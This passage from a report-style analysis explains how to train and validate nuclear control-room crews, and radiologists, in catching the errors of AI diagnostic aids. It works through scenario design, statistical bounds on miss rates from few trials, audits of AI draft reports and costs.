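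A medical reader study can collect hundreds of readings, while a nuclear validation may have only a few crews. A radiology department could combine the strengths of both by testing its own radiologists on a small set of old cases, including several that the software gets wrong, before they start using the software. The law in neither field clearly requires separate results for cases in which the aid is wrong, although those results would best show whether the user catches its errors.

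### Whether AI needs its own rules

Bye thinks existing safety requirements should apply to AI unchanged. The requirements depend on what a system does, so a function that protects the reactor must be just as dependable whether engineers build it from relays, ordinary software or a neural network. If an AI system can't meet the requirement, the plant should either not use it for that function or run it in parallel with a conventional system that can. This approach prevents developers from getting a lower standard by calling a product AI. It also avoids writing rules for a technology that may change before the rules take effect.

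The argument for AI-specific rules is that a general requirement may not specify what evidence to provide. A reviewer with only general principles might accept an average accuracy figure from one applicant and demand tests on unusual combinations of faults from another. The consultants who carried out the NRC's assessment recommended guidance on data quality, tests for rare events, safe responses to failure and documentation of an AI system's computations. Dennis reports that existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily fill those gaps.

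These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a plant can keep the same safety requirement and still need new guidance on how to show that an AI aid meets it. The NRC working group prefers guidance to a new regulation. That is probably the best course for advisory aids in nuclear plants, where binding rules on training and design already exist. Useful guidance would require validation to include scenarios in which the aid gives wrong advice, set a separate criterion for those scenarios, and define which software updates require the plant to repeat the validation.

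The case for a new binding duty is stronger in hospitals, because they do not routinely test users on their own equipment as the nuclear industry does. A rule could require each department to test its radiologists on cases the software gets wrong, with the number of cases depending on the harm a missed finding could do. This would take radiologists' time, and a small department might need to share a test set with others. But without testing, a department would rely on its radiologists to catch the software's errors without knowing how often they do.

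## A training and validation programme worked through

A plant must train its crews when their equipment changes, but under the rules it can decide what to teach about an AI aid and how to test the result. This section uses the example of an imaginary plant with one reactor and seven operating crews. The plant wants to install an aid that ranks up to three likely causes whenever more than ten alarms sound within a minute. All the figures for this plant and its aid are invented, but most of the choices follow from research or rules.

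### What the aid may and may not do

The plant begins with a concept of operations, which describes what people and machines will each do in the changed control room. *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Guidance for Plant Modernization* (Spielman, Mohon and colleagues, 2022) puts this step before detailed design. It calls for operations and training staff to take part from the start and for the amount of human factors work to match the risk of the change. A trainer who joins this early can object to a function that crews would have no way to practise.

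The team writes four rules for the alarm aid:

- It may list causes with the readings for and against each, the time of those readings, and the option "none of these".
- It may not silence, hide or delay an alarm, and the full alarm list stays on its own screen.
- It may not operate equipment or choose a procedure. If its advice conflicts with the procedure, the crew follows the procedure.
- It withholds its ranking until an operator has entered a first view of the cause, which can be "unknown", or until two minutes have passed.

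The alarm rule addresses a problem seen in British mammogram readers, who missed more cancers when the software had not marked them. The procedure rule addresses a problem seen in a simulated chemical plant, where some people stopped using the AI because they thought it contradicted their instructions. Experiments with trainee teachers and veterinary radiologists support asking for a first view, but the two-minute limit is a guess that the plant should test in its simulator.

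The crew also needs instruments that the aid does not use. Important measurements usually have several sensors, so designers can connect the aid to one containment pressure sensor and leave another on a conventional gauge. An operator can discover that the model has misinterpreted good data by reading any of the gauges, but needs a separate sensor if the aid's own sensor has failed. The drawback is that an aid with only one sensor cannot detect a fault by comparing readings.

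### The crew's tasks in four conditions

Analysts next work through the crew's tasks for cases where the aid is right, wrong, silent or unavailable. In their example, a leaking pipe is lowering the water level, which will cause an automatic trip in six minutes.

If the aid correctly ranks the leak first, the crew spends two minutes on immediate actions and a first view, 20 seconds reading the ranking and 40 seconds checking two gauges. That leaves three minutes to isolate the leak. If the aid ranks a faulty feedwater controller first, the same three minutes pass before the crew knows the diagnosis is wrong, and a new diagnosis could take the remaining three. The analysts therefore add a time limit. If two independent readings have not confirmed a cause within three minutes, the crew stops trying to avoid the trip and shuts the reactor down by hand.

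Silence is harder to interpret because the aid may have found no likely cause, received too few alarms to activate, or stopped running. The display has to show which of these has happened, and in every case the crew works from the full alarm list.

The plant cannot use the aid to justify a smaller crew unless that crew also succeeds when the aid is unavailable. In 2015 the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, held a workshop on control room validation. The workshop's report, NEA (2021), recommends testing minimum staffing during preliminary validation, while the plant can still change the staffing level.

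### Objectives that an instructor can observe

An instructor cannot see whether a trainee "understands the limitations of AI". The task analysis gives the plant more useful objectives. During a simulator exercise, a trained operator:

1. states a likely cause, or says that it is unknown, before seeing the ranking
2. confirms the diagnosis on two indications the aid does not use, stating the expected value before reading the actual one
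3. names any important alarm that the top-ranked cause does not explain
4. tells the supervisor whether to accept or reject the diagnosis, and which reading decided the matter
5. acts on a correct diagnosis promptly once the two indications agree
6. announces the loss of the aid and continues from the full alarm list

Operators have to state an expected value because some of the Berlin students opened the right readings without taking them in. If the diagnosis is a faulty controller, an operator would expect normal containment pressure. If the gauge shows the pressure rising, the operator has to say so, and opening the right screen is not enough to pass. Trainees also can't pass by rejecting every diagnosis, because one objective requires them to act promptly.

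### Scenarios and debriefs

Every crew works through five scenarios before the plant switches the aid on. Practice with one kind of failure did not reliably protect students against another kind, so the course includes both wrong diagnoses and missed faults.

| What the aid does | What is happening in the plant | Crew roles | Debrief questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives correct advice | A pipe leaks, and the aid ranks the leak first | One operator confirms it on two separate gauges while the other controls water level | Which readings confirmed the leak? Did checking delay any action? |
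| Gives plausible wrong advice | A pipe leaks, but a failed pressure sensor leads the aid to rank a controller fault first | One operator checks the gauges, and the supervisor asks for evidence against the diagnosis | Which reading contradicted the aid? Who noticed, and who spoke up? |
| Misses a fault | A controller fails and a relief valve sticks open, but the aid lists only the controller | One operator reads the full alarm list, and the technical advisor looks for a second fault | Which alarm did the listed cause leave unexplained? |
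| Gives late advice | The ranking appears after the crew has begun to isolate the leak, and uses readings three minutes old | The supervisor decides whether to continue, and an operator compares old and current readings | What had changed? Did the late advice interrupt a necessary action? |
| Stops working | The screen goes blank halfway through a pump failure | An operator announces the loss, and the supervisor holds a short briefing | What did the crew know without the aid? What did it have to find out again? |

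The shift technical advisor stays independent by forming an opinion without looking at the aid. The Halden researchers did not measure the benefit of a separate advisor, so the plant should compare crews whose advisor can see the aid with crews whose advisor cannot.

To avoid the mistake in Boeing's 737 MAX tests, instructors simulate the sensor failure that causes the wrong diagnosis and the failure's other effects on alarms and gauges.

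Crews must not be able to guess what will happen in a scenario. NuScale Power's *Human Factors Engineering Verification and Validation Implementation Plan* (2024), written for a small modular reactor, gives crews their scenarios in different orders and varies how long the plant runs normally before anything goes wrong. Pedro Trueba Alonso of the Spanish engineering company Tecnatom warns in NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017) that crews can bias results by talking to one another. The plant therefore writes several versions of each scenario, so that the aid is wrong about a leak for one crew and about a pump for another.

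Specialists at the NEA workshop disagreed about how extreme test scenarios should be. Some wanted realistic ones, because a plant has to generalise from the results to ordinary work. Others thought it more important to learn where the system breaks. The imaginary plant runs both realistic and extreme scenarios but reports the results separately, since a miss rate from extreme scenarios does not apply to ordinary upsets.

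After each exercise, the instructor shows the crew which reading could have settled the question and tells them how often the aid errs in realistic tests.

### Practice without the aid, updates and records

Before installing the aid, the plant records how quickly and accurately its crews diagnose faults without it. Afterwards, crews do one in every three alarm exercises without the aid, and instructors compare the results with the earlier records. The fall in unaided detection among Polish colonoscopists is a reason to do this, but no experiment supports the choice of one in three. If unaided diagnosis gets worse, the plant should increase the share of exercises done without the aid.

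The vendor's updates need a separate test, so the plant runs each new version on the same 200 recorded simulator faults before installing it. Suppose the old version is wrong on 12 and the new one on eight. Five of those eight may be faults that the old version diagnosed correctly, so crews will not have practised with those errors. If an update introduces a new kind of error, the plant holds a simulator session. If it adds a function or a source of data, or makes a large change to the display, the plant repeats part of the validation.

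There is some precedent for this. The NRC audited the validation of NuScale's design partly to make sure that later design changes had not undermined the results, a concern that AI updates raise more often.

Operators record every use of the aid, including their first view, the aid's top-ranked cause, the decision, the reading that settled it and the cause that engineers later establish. A count of overrides alone would be misleading. If the plant has 20 alarm floods a year and the aid is wrong in 6% of them, the aid makes about 1.2 errors a year, and each of the seven crews meets one roughly every six years. The chance that it makes no errors in a given year is 29%. A year without overrides could therefore mean that the aid made no errors or that a crew accepted one, and only the later investigation of each event can show which.

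The plant has to keep these records for years to learn much from them. Six months of logs, the minimum that the EU AI Act sets for high-risk systems, would cover only about ten alarm floods. Managers should also avoid disciplining operators for reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong, or the records will soon contain very few overrides.

### How much a test without misses proves

Suppose crews face wrong advice in *n* independent trials and catch it every time. If their true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

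*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Wrong-advice trials, with no misses | Highest miss rate consistent with the result | Where a test of this size might come from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | NuScale Power's minimum of two crews for each scenario |
| 4 | 53% | The upper end of Tecnatom's suggested three or four crews |
| 10 | 26% | Ten crews with one trial each |
| 21 | 13% | Three crews with seven scenarios each, as at Shin Hanul in South Korea |
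| 59 | 5% | More crews than one plant has |

The validations at NuScale and Shin Hanul did not test AI aids. The table shows what tests of those sizes could prove if every run included one piece of wrong advice.

After ten trials without a miss, a plant still cannot rule out that crews miss about one wrong diagnosis in four. One miss in the ten would raise the upper limit on the miss rate to 39%. To bring that limit down to 5%, a plant would need 59 trials with no misses, or 93 with at most one.

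A large test that allows no misses would also fail many good crews. If crews truly miss 1% of wrong diagnoses, they have a 45% chance of at least one miss in 59 trials. The plant therefore has to decide before the test how many misses it will allow, because relaxing the standard afterwards would make a pass meaningless.

If each of the plant's seven crews faced nine wrong diagnoses, there would be 63 trials, but trials with the same crew are not independent. With a correlation of 0.2 between trials in the same crew, the 63 trials would be equivalent to only about 24 independent ones, and the upper limit would be about 12%.

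### Validation with few crews

Nuclear validation cannot rely on statistics alone because, as Nathan Lau of Virginia Tech points out in the NEA's collection of workshop papers, plants rarely choose crews or scenarios at random. In *Novices as models of expert operators*, the NRC used students in place of operators, who are scarce. Similar students could help the plant choose a layout for the aid's screen, but the final test needs the plant's own crews.

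Testing in stages can yield more evidence from a few crews. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* argues that repeated early evaluations can form the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. NEA's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) sets out a series of tests from the early concept to the plant in service. The imaginary plant first runs the aid alone on its 200 recorded faults, then gives operators a prototype screen, and finally tests full crews in the complete simulator.

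Experts who reviewed a draft of the NEA report doubted that anyone could soundly pool raw data from different stages, so the final version combines each stage's conclusions instead. Ten successful trials with a prototype and ten with the finished aid therefore do not count as 20 trials of the same system. The prototype trials can still show that the designers found a confusing label and corrected it.

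For this aid, the final test also needs a separate criterion for whether the crew acts on wrong advice. In NEA's account of the workshop, Robert Fuld of Westinghouse recommended that validation use as few pass-or-fail criteria as possible, all tied to safety limits. With only those criteria, a crew could follow the aid's wrong diagnosis and pass because an automatic system protected the reactor. Response times, gauge checks and workload ratings can help explain the result.

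The workshop participants disagreed about how to treat a single failure. One view was that a crew's failure to meet a safety objective fails the validation. Another was that one failure without a pattern is an aberration. With only four crews, a pattern is unlikely to show, and one miss is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. The plant should treat the miss as a design problem until it has found the cause. Instructors are used to grading operators, so they have to remember that the validation is testing the design.

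Fuld argued that even a complete success only corroborates the design, while a failure shows that it is not yet adequate. Skraaning, the Halden researcher, compared the final judgement to a court case in which people weigh different kinds of evidence without a formula. The NRC's *Integrated System Validation* calls for a defensible inference from the tests to real operation, based on how well the tests represent the system and its performance, how sound their design is, and whether the statistical conclusions hold.

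After ten clean trials, the plant could reasonably claim that trained crews rejected the wrong diagnoses they faced under the conditions tested, and that the team had corrected every serious design problem it found. Ten trials are too few to show that crews catch 95% of the aid's errors, so the safety case should assume that they miss about a quarter, and show that automatic protection and the emergency procedures keep the reactor safe when crews miss an error.

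### Adapting the programme for radiology

A radiologist who edits AI draft reports needs a similar programme, with more cases and no crew. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) proposes training before use, checking during use and auditing afterwards. The proposal is for sonographers, who take ultrasound images, but the sequence also suits radiologists.

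Training should give error rates for each kind of finding. Elnaeem describes a study in which nurses with no ultrasound experience used AI guidance to take heart images. Experts judged the images adequate for assessing left ventricle size in 98.8% of patients, but for assessing the size of a major vein in only 57.5%. A radiologist likewise needs to know whether a draft is weaker on small lung nodules than on fluid.

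For each case, the radiologist examines the image and records the main findings before the software shows the draft. The radiologist then compares the two, returns to the image wherever they differ, and searches again for anything that may be missing from both. These steps reduce the time that drafts save. At Northwestern Medicine, drafts saved an average of 29 seconds per X-ray report, so a first note that took ten seconds to write would leave 19 seconds of the saving, and one that took 30 seconds would use up all of it.

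To audit the results, a second radiologist reads a sample of images without seeing the draft or the signed report, then identifies errors in the draft and checks which ones remain in the signed report. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error. An audit of 1,000 reports would find about 50, and if the original radiologists had corrected 30 of them, the estimated correction rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. An audit of 200 reports would find only about ten errors, too few for a useful estimate.

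Testing with old cases that have known draft errors is more efficient. At Northwestern's average speed, a radiologist could edit 59 flawed drafts mixed with 177 good ones in about ten and a half hours, spread over a year. A nuclear plant might struggle to get 59 wrong-advice trials from all its crews combined. The radiologist's result would apply only to that person and those kinds of errors. The department should use archived cases, so that no false draft enters a real patient's record.

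Radiologists also read some cases without AI each month, and the department compares their accuracy with a baseline from before the software was introduced. As in the control room, the right amount of unaided practice is unknown. Elnaeem recommends rechecking automated measurements after a software update, and the department can recheck drafts too by running the new version on its archived cases.

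### Which steps rest on evidence

Elnaeem labels each recommendation according to whether it rests on professional and legal requirements, evidence or personal judgement. The main steps here can be labelled the same way.

| Step | Basis | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Practising with wrong diagnoses and missed faults | Experiments | Most participants were students, and researchers tested them within about a week |
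| Recording a first view before seeing the aid's answer | Experiments | None tested control room crews or written radiology reports |
| Stating the expected value before reading a gauge | Judgement | An experiment revealed the problem, but nobody has tested this remedy |
| Updating training when equipment changes | Rule for nuclear plants | The rule does not say which AI updates require a simulator session |
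| Testing crews with failed instruments | NRC guidance | The guidance sets no miss rate for wrong AI advice |
| Keeping separate instruments and the full alarm list | Judgement, supported by accidents and reader studies | Designers must decide which instruments the aid may use |
| Practising without the aid | Judgement, supported by one field study | Nobody knows how much practice is enough |
| Recording overrides and auditing unedited errors | Judgement | Small samples may take years to show a change |

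If time is short, a plant should keep the practice with failures and the simulator tests, and reduce the classroom lectures, because a crew can learn the aid's main limitations during the debriefs.

### Cost

According to Lau's paper, American operators spend about five weeks a year in simulator training, or 200 hours at 40 hours a week. If every scenario takes 90 minutes including its debrief, the five introductory scenarios would take each crew 7.5 hours. In later years, two scenarios with the aid and one without would take 4.5 hours a year, about 2% of simulator training.

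Putting all seven crews through the five validation scenarios would take 52.5 hours in the simulator. Trueba Alonso says documenting and interpreting a validation can take three or four times as long as running it, which would add about 160 to 210 hours. Analysts' time may therefore cost more than simulator time.

Trying to prove a very low miss rate takes much more simulator time. Running 63 wrong-advice trials, with three correct-advice scenarios for each, would keep every crew in the simulator for 54 hours. That is more than a quarter of its yearly training, and it would crowd out practice for accidents unrelated to the aid. Pooling results from several plants' ordinary training would spread the trials across more crews, but the plants would have to use the same version of the aid and score crews alike. Lau suggests that such training data could also give validation teams a baseline.

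### AI that writes scenarios and scores trainees

AI might reduce some of these costs. In August 2026, Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, a maker of nuclear plant simulators, announced that they would add Nuclearn's AI to GSE's products (Nuclearn, 2026). According to the companies, instructors will be able to describe a scenario in ordinary language, get an automatic summary of how trainees performed, and create quizzes that adapt to each person. These are claims about planned products, and the announcement includes no test results.

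Writing scenarios is the safer use of a language model, because an instructor can run each one before a crew sees it. The model could quickly produce ten versions of a leak, so crews would find it hard to tell one another what to expect. But it might favour familiar accidents or invent a combination of faults that the plant could not produce. Operators and engineers should therefore choose the faults and use the AI to vary timing, weather and minor equipment problems.

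Scoring is riskier because an automatic summary might count an opened display as a successful check. High overall agreement with instructors would prove little. If crews meet 95% of their objectives, software that marked every objective as met would agree with a perfect instructor 95% of the time while missing every failure. The plant should compare the software with two instructors who score the same recordings independently, and report how many failures the software misses. Instructors should also write their own scores before seeing the automatic summary.

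Nuclearn separately plans to use simulator data to develop decision support for operators. An aid developed using simulated leaks may recognise them more easily than real ones, so testing it in the same simulator could overstate its accuracy. Validation should include faults modelled by a separate team and records of real plant events, none of which the developers have used.
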